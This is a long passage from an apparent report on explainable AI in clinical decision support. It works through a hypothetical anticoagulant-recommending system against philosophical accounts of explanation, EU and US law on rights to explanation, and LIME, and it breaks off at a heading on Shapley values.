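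On James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second, and an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. For a decision support system, this can mean explaining the system's output or explaining the patient's illness. Calf pain, for example, can predict an embolism without causing it. Deleting it from a patient's record might lower a model's estimate of the risk, so the entry helps explain the output. But a painkiller would not dissolve the clot, so the pain does not explain the illness. A method that varies the inputs and records how the output changes identifies only causes of the output.

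Peter Lipton pointed out that people who ask why something happened often have a particular alternative in mind. Untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, a disease of the brain, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, Jones's syphilis explains the difference only if Smith never had syphilis. On Lipton's view, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other.

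"Why the full dose?" is therefore more than one question. The clot may explain why PE-TER recommends the full dose rather than no treatment, but not why it recommends the full dose rather than a short course, because both treat the clot. Ploug and Holm argue that physicians who diagnose by inference to the best explanation can answer such questions because they have already compared the alternatives, whereas most AI systems go straight from the data to a classification. This is slightly too strong, because a system that gives one disease a 77% chance and another 10% has ranked them, even if the screen doesn't show which finding put one ahead of the other.

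### Explanation and the asker's purpose

On other accounts, whether an answer explains something depends on what the asker wants to know. Ploug and Holm build on a 1962 paper by John Passmore, who noted that an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the answer that all men are mortal. Van Fraassen made a similar idea more precise by dividing a why-question into three parts: the fact in question, the alternatives the asker has in mind, and the kind of connection the answer must have to the fact, such as a cause or a purpose. The context determines the last two. A hospital pharmacist who asks why PE-TER recommended the full dose may want to know how it allowed for the patient's kidneys. The patient may want to know why anyone is suggesting anticoagulants again after the trouble they caused last time.

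Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn this approach into a framework for medical AI. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purpose requires. Anyone who claims that a system is or isn't explainable should therefore be able to answer four questions, and these have fairly definite answers in Dr. Parker's case.

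- Who is the audience, and what is the purpose? Dr. Parker has to choose a treatment tonight.
- What must she be able to infer? She needs to judge whether the recommendation still holds for a patient who bleeds easily.
- What information would allow this? She would need to know how many patients in the comparison group had kidney disease or an earlier bleed, and how they fared on each treatment.
- Who supplies it? It could be the manufacturer, the hospital or the software itself.

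The figure of 0.31 supports none of these inferences, though it might help an engineer check whether PE-TER uses the scan at all.

Nyrup and Robinson describe five obstacles to explainability. The owner may keep the information secret, the audience may lack the technical vocabulary, or the model may be too complex to reason about. The model's inputs may not match any concept the audience has. Finally, the audience may recognise the inputs but not know enough to connect them with the outcome. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate this last obstacle with an imaginary system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in a car park across town. The rule is simple and the inputs are familiar, but nobody can say why activity there should predict a jam at the junction.

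Song and colleagues developed a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries would recover consciousness within 12 months. It was a linear formula with nine inputs, taken from brain scans and a few clinical details, and its predictions were 88% accurate on outside data. Its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for researchers, because researchers can easily compare the inputs with earlier findings about the brain.

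The paper finds the model only partly explainable to physicians. A physician who wants to use it at a new hospital has to judge whether it will work for different patients. The model relies on activity in a brain network that depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect, and nobody knows whether these differences would make its predictions less accurate. A physician at the bedside has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Suppose a blood enzyme also predicts recovery. One patient gets a high score of 18 from the model but tests negative for the enzyme, while another scores 13 and tests positive. Which of them should have priority for therapy depends partly on whether the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, in which case the blood test adds little.

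Even a model that anyone can read in full may fail to give a physician what she needs. Here she needs medical knowledge that nobody has yet, and no method for explaining the model can supply it.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen that almost anything can count as an explanation if the asker's interests decide what is relevant. In Nyrup and Robinson's adaptation of their example, relatives who believe in astrology ask why an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the position of the stars helps them tell a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that this would be a good explanation if a coherent story were the only purpose. But they reply that in medicine people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a comforting story would be paternalistic. The reply is reasonable, but it means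 that the definition rules out comforting falsehoods only if whoever applies the framework includes accuracy among the purposes.

### How the model works, whether it is right, and what to do

A physician who asks for an explanation may want to know how the model produced its output, why the output is likely to be true, or why acting on it would be right for this patient. The answers can be very different. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than the general population, which struck physicians as plainly wrong.

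Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, use the asthma case to show what explanation methods leave out. How the model worked is easy to explain, since a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. The prediction was also accurate, because patients with asthma got faster and more intensive care and so died less often. But the low risk depended on that care, so it would have been a terrible reason to send a patient with asthma home.

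Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of influential features would not have cleared up the confusion. It would have put asthma at the top and left out the intensive care, which consisted of many measures that each predicted little. They may underrate the list, because a physician who saw that asthma counted as protective would at least know to investigate, although she would need to know about hospital practice to find the explanation.

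Understanding a causal mechanism is not enough to decide on a treatment either. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of dopamine. Because dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, physicians used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. They were right about its effect on urine, but they stopped using it this way after randomized trials associated it with more deaths and more kidney injury.

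Sometimes it isn't clear what a model's output means. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. Most developers claimed to follow the same international definition, but most interpretations left out its criterion for urine output, which is the best guide to prognosis. Even developers who kept the criterion could apply it using the patient's measured, estimated or ideal weight. A PE-TER forecast of bleeding would raise the same problem. Developers who counted only bleeds that needed a transfusion would report a lower risk than developers who also counted nosebleeds.

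Suppose that Dr. Parker knows exactly how PE-TER works, what its terms mean and that its forecasts are correct. Of every 100 patients like hers (the numbers are invented), 3 will have another clot without anticoagulants and 1 will have one on the full dose. The full dose will also raise the number of serious bleeds from 1 to 4. It therefore prevents 2 clots and causes 3 bleeds, so it is the better choice only if a clot is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed. Dr. Parker cannot learn from the model's workings or its accuracy whether this is true for her patient, who fears bleeding.

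### What patients ask

Ploug and Holm think that many patients, perhaps most, trust their physician and ask for no explanation. Others will have questions, and the two authors list some that a patient could reasonably ask about a diagnosis involving AI. Slightly condensed, they are:

- Why do you think I have this disease, and does all the evidence point to it?
- What alternatives did you consider?
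- What did the AI advise, and why did you follow that advice or reject it?
- How good is the AI?
- What information does it use about me, and where does it get it?
- I have heard that some systems are racially biased. Is this one?
- Who developed it, and are there conflicts of interest?
- My neighbour has the same symptoms and a different diagnosis. Why is mine not the same?
- Can you explain the AI's advice?

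Patients who know something about machine learning might also ask what data the developers used and whether anyone has tested the system on people from their own population.

Explanation methods mostly address the last item on the list. Ploug and Holm trace the other questions to three concerns. Some patients want to know how certain the diagnosis is before they make a serious decision. They need to hear how accurate the AI is and why the physician did or did not rely on it. Others expected a different diagnosis and need a contrastive explanation of why the evidence doesn't support it. Others suspect a problem with the process, and what they need depends on the suspicion. A worry about commercial influence calls for a different answer from a worry about badly trained staff.

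A physician who answers a patient's literal question may miss the concern behind it. In one of Ploug and Holm's examples, a patient asks why the ultrasound scan used a contrast agent. The physician explains that the agent reflects sound and makes tissue with a high blood flow look brighter. This is correct, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the physician suspects cancer. AI adds a difficulty, because patients often get an explanation that has been simplified twice, first by the explanation method and then by the physician.

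Ploug and Holm overstate part of their case against current methods. They write that most methods describe how a system classifies patients in general, not why it reached a particular result. That is true of some methods, but LIME fits its formula around a single case, and a heat map shows what influenced the result for one image. They also wrote the list of questions themselves, so it shows which questions would be reasonable but not how often patients ask them. Still, a better heat map would not show a patient who built the system or why the physician followed its advice.

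Patients who think a diagnosis is wrong want more than an explanation, and Ploug and Holm argue that they need an effective way to contest it, which may include a right to a second opinion. In earlier work, Ploug and Holm named four things patients need to know to do this: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the health professionals. Dr. Parker's patient could contest the full dose by pointing out that PE-TER has no information about the bad experiences with anticoagulants. Dr. Parker would then have to reconsider, whether or not anyone could explain PE-TER's output.

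### Reasons owed to the public

Health ministries and hospitals also use AI to make decisions, such as how to ration treatment. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations must be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Maclure draws on the idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise power over others owe them reasons they could accept. Human officials often reason opaquely too, but courts, appeals and administrative reviews make up for this, and Maclure sees no comparable institutions for black-box AI.

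Da Silva (2023) replies in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the institutions already exist but need strengthening. Before a tool reaches a patient, it may have to pass ethics review, clinical trials, a regulator's review of safety and efficacy, and a public insurer's review of costs and benefits. Professional guidelines and liability law then govern its use. These institutions can justify using a tool without explaining its inner workings, as they already do for drugs. Da Silva admits that their standards are often too low, calls for stricter ones, and defends unexplained AI mainly where the risk is lower.

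Da Silva tests the argument with an imaginary tool that has performed excellently for years across diverse populations and has led to better long-term health than the average provider's recommendations had. An explanation method then gives an odd account of which inputs matter to the tool. Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market. This seems right if the evidence is as good as it is in the example, which is rare for a new system.

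The reply answers Maclure on whether a government may license or fund a tool. It doesn't settle whether an individual patient should take the full dose, because a regulator can have excellent reasons for approving PE-TER that don't bear on that decision. Da Silva thinks informed consent requires only telling the patient the risks and benefits of the options and warning them that nobody knows how the AI reached its advice.

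### The case for proven accuracy

Da Silva's position is one version of a wider view that careful testing can justify using AI without explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, arguing that medicine's knowledge of causes is fragmentary and that physicians often know a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

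Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that testing should take priority over explanation, and that regulators should restrict AI systems to specific tasks on which they have proved accurate.

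Choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate one could harm patients. Suppose a black box misses 4 of every 100 cancers and a model that physicians can interpret misses 7. A hospital that insists on the interpretable model would miss 3 more cancers in every 100. This is why some defenders of accuracy call a general preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice".

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue against explanation methods themselves. Such a method is usually another algorithm, and it may produce an appealing heat map or decision tree while ignoring variables that mattered. If physicians must see inside the medical algorithm before they can trust it, they must see inside the explanation method too. Durán and Jongsma propose basing trust on reliability instead, an approach they call computational reliabilism. As Theunissen and Browning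 describe it, developers test a system on data it has not learned from, compare it with its competitors and predecessors, and consult experts throughout the design.

This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it looks convincing, but it is weaker against explanation methods that researchers have tested. If a record of reliable results can justify trust in a diagnostic algorithm that nobody can follow, a similar record could justify trust in a method that explains it.

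Durán and Jongsma think that reliability justifies a physician in believing an algorithm's output, but that choosing what to do requires further deliberation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but focus on this gap between justified belief and justified action. They also question the comparison between black-box algorithms and drugs. Pierce and colleagues quote them as saying that aspirin works the same way over time, while many black boxes change as they take in new data, and that the people who make an algorithm decide how it works.

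Accuracy is also harder to establish for treatment than for diagnosis. A better scan can show whether a patient has the clot a system reported, but if a patient takes the full dose PE-TER recommends, nobody can observe what would have happened with monitoring instead. Good evidence would require a trial comparing patients whose physicians used PE-TER with patients whose physicians did not, and the investigators would have to decide how to weigh bleeds against clots.

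A high overall score can also hide poor advice for a small group. Suppose a system is right for 92% of 9,900 ordinary patients but only 60% of 100 patients with kidney disease and an earlier bleed. Its overall accuracy is still 91.7%. Defenders of accuracy can accept this point, since the remedy is more detailed testing, not an explanation of each output.

### Whether machines face a double standard

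Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explanations. They found no consensus and no trend over time, and they side with those who consider explanations unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the final decision. They think critics ask more of AI than of ordinary medicine. Physicians diagnose idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause, and diagnose by exclusion when nothing else fits. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, yet nobody argues that these patients cannot give informed consent.

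Blackman and Veerapen compare AI systems to clinical guidelines, which they call black boxes too because about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Physicians consult guidelines, consider the whole patient and sometimes depart from them. They could treat an AI system's output the same way.

A guideline, however, usually states its reasons, the strength of the evidence and the patients it covers. If the only support is expert opinion, the physician can give the recommendation less weight. PE-TER gives Dr. Parker the same kind of instruction whether it is supported by three similar cases or thousands of them.

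The comparison with drugs has a similar weakness. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who points out that a physician may not know how lithium works but does know why she is prescribing it. She could decide against it because her patient's age group hardly appeared in the trials. With a black box, she does not know which considerations led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data. That works for age or ethnicity if the developers publish the figures. It is less useful for a combination of features, such as kidney disease with an old bleed and a very small clot.

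The double-standard charge is partly right. Hospitals test physicians' accuracy much less often than they could test software, and it would be inconsistent to reject every system whose workings nobody can follow while accepting a specialist's unexplained intuition. But the specialist, like the radiologist who says "artefact", can look again when a colleague objects.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can never improve performance and may reduce it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best of them can equal but never beat the best algorithm overall. This is true, but developers have to choose among the algorithms they have built, and Blackman and Veerapen concede that a particular explainable one may outperform a particular black box. The argument is also only about the algorithm's performance, while the patient's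 outcome depends on what the physician does with the output.

### Applying evidence to one patient

Sune Holm (not Søren Holm, Ploug's co-author) argued in 2023 that evidence-based medicine gives physicians a reason to want explanations. It requires them to use the best available evidence, but also to interpret it and apply it to the patient's circumstances and wishes. Holm thinks physicians are responsible for the evidence they bring to a decision and need the means to judge it.

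Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a black box ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a patient with breast cancer. The physician can tell the patient that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect. But she cannot say why this operation is likely to work better than a less drastic one, which is probably what the patient most wants to know. Holm requires an explanation only where physician and patient are supposed to decide together.

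Blackman and Veerapen could reply that a physician with other knowledge about the treatments can explain her own reasoning without the system's help, and that a physician with none could not assess the system's explanation anyway. But physicians can often judge a consideration that had not occurred to them. The nurse in Lim and colleagues' example could not say why she feared a cardiac arrest, but she could use the breathing pattern once the system highlighted it.

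Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue on more practical grounds in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that a system they refuse to use helps nobody. This gives developers a reason to build interpretable systems, though it does not show that clinicians are right to prefer them.

### Explanations from institutions

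Theunissen and Browning think that both sides of the dispute look for the answer in the technology. A physician can't learn from an accuracy score or a heat map whether the people behind a system understood her work. Theunissen and Browning argue that developers and hospitals owe her an institutional explanation of what they designed the system to do, which choices and values shaped it, how clinicians took part, where it is likely to fail and how often someone checks it.

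One of their examples is a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit images. In clinics, many images were blurred or dark, and the system often could not read them, which made it a burden on the nurses. The clinics could have foreseen this problem if they had known which images the developers used.

An institutional explanation also has to stay up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when little better information was available. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and they think it was no longer acceptable to rely on the algorithm without independent tests.

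They also describe a patient who had completed gruelling chemotherapy that led to the removal of her cancer. A system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her to agree. They could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is an anecdote from a friend of one of the authors, but it shows what information the staff needed to help her weigh the prediction against the misery of more treatment.

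Dr. Parker could have learned from an institutional explanation that PE-TER draws on data from otherwise healthy patients, the fact she most needs. Such an explanation also identifies people who are accountable for the system. It would not include how PE-TER weighed this patient's old bleed, so if she and the patient disagree with the recommendation, they still need an explanation of that particular recommendation.

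### What each view requires in practice

The views ask different things of the hospital that buys PE-TER and of the physician who uses it.

| View | What the hospital needs | What Dr. Parker tells a patient who asks why |
|---|---|---|
| Proven accuracy, as Blackman and Veerapen defend it | Test results, and details of the patients in the training data | Her own reasons, with PE-TER's advice as one piece of evidence |
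| Reliability, as Durán and Jongsma understand it | Evidence that the system is reliable, and physicians with the skills to use it | Why a reliable forecast does or does not make treatment desirable |
| Public justification, as Da Silva understands it | Strict independent review before and after the system goes on sale | The risks and benefits of each option, and that PE-TER is opaque |
| Pragmatism, from Nyrup and Robinson | A decision about what users must be able to infer, and the information for it | Whatever the patient needs for the choice at hand |
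| Sune Holm's view of shared decisions | Explanations of individual recommendations | Why the full dose ranks above monitoring |
| Institutional explanation, from Theunissen and Browning | A record of design choices and known weaknesses, and a schedule of audits | Who built and tested PE-TER, and on which patients |
| Contestability, from Ploug and Holm | A way for patients to challenge the advice | An answer to the particular worry, and perhaps a second opinion |

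A hospital could meet most of these demands at once. Pierce and colleagues try to reconcile accuracy and explanation by distinguishing between current and future patients. They consider accuracy sufficient for current patients most of the time. Researchers should still look for causal explanations, because a system that relies on accidental correlations may fail when circumstances change.

The conflict becomes serious when a hospital must choose between a more accurate black box and a less accurate system that explains its advice. The case for the black box is strong for a yes-or-no diagnosis that a later test can check, but much weaker for Dr. Parker's decision, where the right treatment depends partly on what the patient fears. If PE-TER's makers have tested it on too few patients with kidney disease and an earlier bleed, even someone who cares only about proven accuracy has little reason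 to follow its advice tonight.

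## What the law accepts as a meaningful explanation

A court or regulator that receives a complaint has to decide whether a particular explanation was good enough. European Union (EU) law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. The main American test for medical software gives patients no such right, but it exempts software from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, professionals can check the basis of its recommendations. These laws mostly concern whether the stated considerations produced the advice, whether anyone can object to it, and who is responsible for it. They largely leave physicians to judge whether those considerations are medically relevant.

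### The right to "meaningful information"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to learn whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. If it does, Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The decisions in question, described in Article 22, rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who face such a decision can usually ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

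The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

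The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false and appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

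The CJEU held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, an organisation cannot refuse to explain its method just because it is complicated. The judges reasoned that the right exists to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

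The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" are closer to "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. Their reading resembles Nyrup and Robinson's view that an explanation must serve its audience's purpose, but it also requires that the explanation always be true.

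CK could not necessarily check for herself whether the explanation was true. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally put business secrets ahead of the right of access. The authority or court may therefore be the only outsider that can check whether an explanation matches what the software did.

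### Advice that a physician reviews

Suppose Dr. Parker works in Vienna. She reads PE-TER's recommendation and chooses the treatment herself, so the decision does not seem to rest solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, thinks most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 for this reason. The physician's oversight is meant to protect patients, but it may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

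An earlier CJEU judgment, on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, makes the boundary less clear. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By analogy, PE-TER's output might count as an automated decision in a hospital whose physicians almost always follow it.

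The analogy is uncertain, because a physician has a duty to examine the patient and a phone company has no comparable duty to customers. It would also, oddly, give the strongest claim to an explanation to patients whose physicians gave the advice the least thought. Dr. Parker's patient would have hardly any claim, because Dr. Parker disagrees with PE-TER.

The GDPR gives hospitals a legal reason to keep a physician involved. It generally prohibits solely automated decisions based on health data, unless the patient explicitly consents or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest.

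### Articles 86 and 13 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system. The deployer must explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

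Most medical AI is high-risk because it counts as a medical device that needs approval from an independent assessor. Such devices come under Annex I, not Annex III. In Eglovitch (2026), *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the lawyer Nils Lölfing estimates that this covers devices from roughly Class IIa upwards, which leaves out only the lowest-risk class. PE-TER would almost certainly be one of the covered devices, so Dr. Parker's patient could not use Article 86 to ask about its recommendation. The wording of Article 86 is much narrower than Ankolekar's description of the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

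Annex III does include some medical uses. The law firm Osborne Clarke summarises the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on them in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The guidelines cover systems that rank patients in an emergency department, systems that assess risks or set prices for health insurance, and some systems that sort patients by stage of disease from their gait or heart signals. A clinician's review does not take a system off the list. Dr. Parker's patient could therefore ask why the software put other people ahead in the emergency queue, but not why it recommended an anticoagulant. That might change if the hospital had bought one product for both tasks, because the draft allows regulators to treat several connected modules as a single system.

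Article 13 covers medical devices too, but it sets out manufacturers' duties to deployers. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. These instructions come close to the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning recommend, but Article 13 gives patients no right to them.

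Many of these duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the regulation also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A hospital that refuses a patient's request before December 2027 could therefore argue that the law does not yet classify any system as high-risk.

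Article 13 might not apply to PE-TER even after 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and the hospital in the case has used PE-TER for more than five years. If PE-TER is intended for public authorities, its maker must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The European Union also instructed the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements, including those of Article 13, because the law on medical devices already protects patients equally well.

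### Independent review in the United States

The American test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

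The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its current reading of the law in the non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, which inputs it uses and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. Developers should also describe the data well enough for a physician to judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient, point out missing information and, ideally, show how the software applied its logic to that patient.

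Some of the FDA's examples closely resemble Dr. Parker's problem. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because physicians cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. A program that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because it does not identify the studies whose participants most resembled the patient. A program for chronic lung disease passes. It compares the patient with people of similar age and disease severity and points out gaps in the data. If PE-TER showed its comparisons this way, Dr. Parker could see whether they included people with kidney disease and an old bleed.

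An explanation cannot meet the test if the physician has no time to read it. The FDA expects people to rely too much on automated suggestions when they must act urgently, so software for time-critical decisions fails the test however good its explanations are. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". Dr. Parker's patient is stable, but Dr. Parker has to choose a treatment tonight, and many emergency patients with an embolism are less stable. PE-TER would probably fail on this ground alone. It would also fail if it analysed the CT scan directly instead of using the radiologist's report.

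Software may reach physicians without FDA review if they can check the basis of its recommendations. Otherwise, it can still be sold, but it remains a device under the agency's oversight. In this part of American law, an explanation therefore partly replaces regulation. This is reasonable if physicians really do review the basis of the recommendations. If they only glance at it, nobody may have examined the software properly.

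### Two explanations from PE-TER

Suppose PE-TER gives Dr. Parker a feature attribution showing that the clot raised the score for the full dose by 0.31, while the old bleed lowered it by 0.04 and the kidney disease by 0.03. A language model added to PE-TER also generates a paragraph explaining that a second clot could be fatal and that this danger outweighs the risk of another bleed.

If the GDPR right applied, the bare numbers would probably fail, because a patient could not tell what they meant. The hospital would do better to tell the patient in plain words that the clot counted strongly for treatment and the old bleed only slightly against it. That would identify the data PE-TER used, but not whether a more recent bleed would have changed the recommendation. The explanation would also have to describe the procedure PE-TER "actually applied", and a feature attribution may only roughly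 approximate that procedure.

The language model's paragraph easily meets the requirement of plain language, but it may not describe what PE-TER actually did. The Austrian court suspected the same problem in CK's case. Equal weighting was an intelligible explanation, but it did not appear to match the score that had led to her being refused the contract. If PE-TER never weighed the danger of a clot against that of a bleed, the paragraph fails, however medically sensible it is.

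Article 86 would be easier to satisfy, if it covered PE-TER at all. The hospital would have to explain PE-TER's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Dr. Parker could probably do this herself, without the attribution or the paragraph, by telling the patient what PE-TER recommended, whether she followed it, and why. But if she had simply accepted the recommendation, she would have few reasons of her own to give, and Article 86 does not specify how much she would then have to find out about PE-TER's reasons. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If BEUC is right, it would not be enough to tell the patient that the system advised it.

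Under Article 13, both explanations might help Dr. Parker interpret a given output, but neither would replace instructions about accuracy, limitations and suitable patients. The result is similar under the FDA's guidance. The attribution supplies the key variables that were missing from the mammogram program, but not the data or the test results. The paragraph could supply more if it cited the current guideline and described how the patient matched it.

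It is less clear whether the paragraph would then give the "basis" of the recommendation. If the word means the medical grounds, Dr. Parker can check the guideline and judge the advice, however PE-TER produced it. But "basis" could also mean what led PE-TER to its output, and a well-referenced paragraph could still describe that falsely. The FDA recommends disclosing both the medical sources and the software's logic, which suggests it means both. Usability tests, which the FDA says some developers may need, could show whether physicians understand the paragraph, but not whether it describes how PE-TER reached its recommendation.

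None of the tests requires PE-TER to reply to an objection. Under the GDPR, a person who contests an automated decision can ask for a human to intervene, so the organisation, not the software, has the duty to be open to objections. Each law also makes a person or organisation responsible, whether the data controller, the hospital or the manufacturer.

### Whether patients can use what they receive

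The American test applies only to software for health professionals. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, so no explanation could exempt it. In Europe, the GDPR requires clear and plain language, but the CJEU did not require organisations to check whether people understand what they are told.

Many patients probably would not understand an explanation of AI advice. Ankolekar cites a policy brief in which between 22% and 58% of EU citizens reported difficulty finding, understanding, judging or using the information they need to deal with health services. The problem was greater among older people, poorer people and those in rural areas. These figures are self-reported and cover health information in general, so they don't measure how many patients would misunderstand an explanation of AI advice. But such an explanation often includes probabilities, which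 even many highly educated people find hard to interpret. More technical detail can make things worse, because overwhelmed patients tend to leave the decision to the physician.

Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer these questions after the consultation, though none of the laws described here requires them to. Dr. Parker could ask her patient to explain in their own words why PE-TER recommends the full dose and what would happen with monitoring instead.

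## Technical tests of methods that explain a model afterwards

The CJEU interprets the GDPR as requiring an explanation to describe the procedure an organisation actually applied. Inspecting a feature attribution or a heat map cannot show whether it does this, so the method that produced it has to be tested against the model. These tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. They therefore mainly concern one of the four conditions on a discursive reason, that the reason played a part in producing the advice.

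### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. A doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache support the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME produces this list in five steps.

1. It describes the patient as a set of features that a person can understand, such as symptoms.
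2. It makes many altered copies of the patient by removing features at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the patient.
5. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a few features.

The weights in this sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

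where f is the model and x is the patient. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice rules out any formula with more than a chosen number of features. L measures how badly the formula imitates the model near this patient:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which features are present or absent. The term πₓ(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the patient. Whoever sets up LIME decides how fast it shrinks.

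Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no simple sum will imitate a model well if the model behaves in a complicated way even for very similar patients. They suggested measuring the remaining error and showing it to the user. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, adds that the short list may leave out a clinically relevant factor, and that LIME's weights need not add up to the patient's score.

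### How Shapley values work

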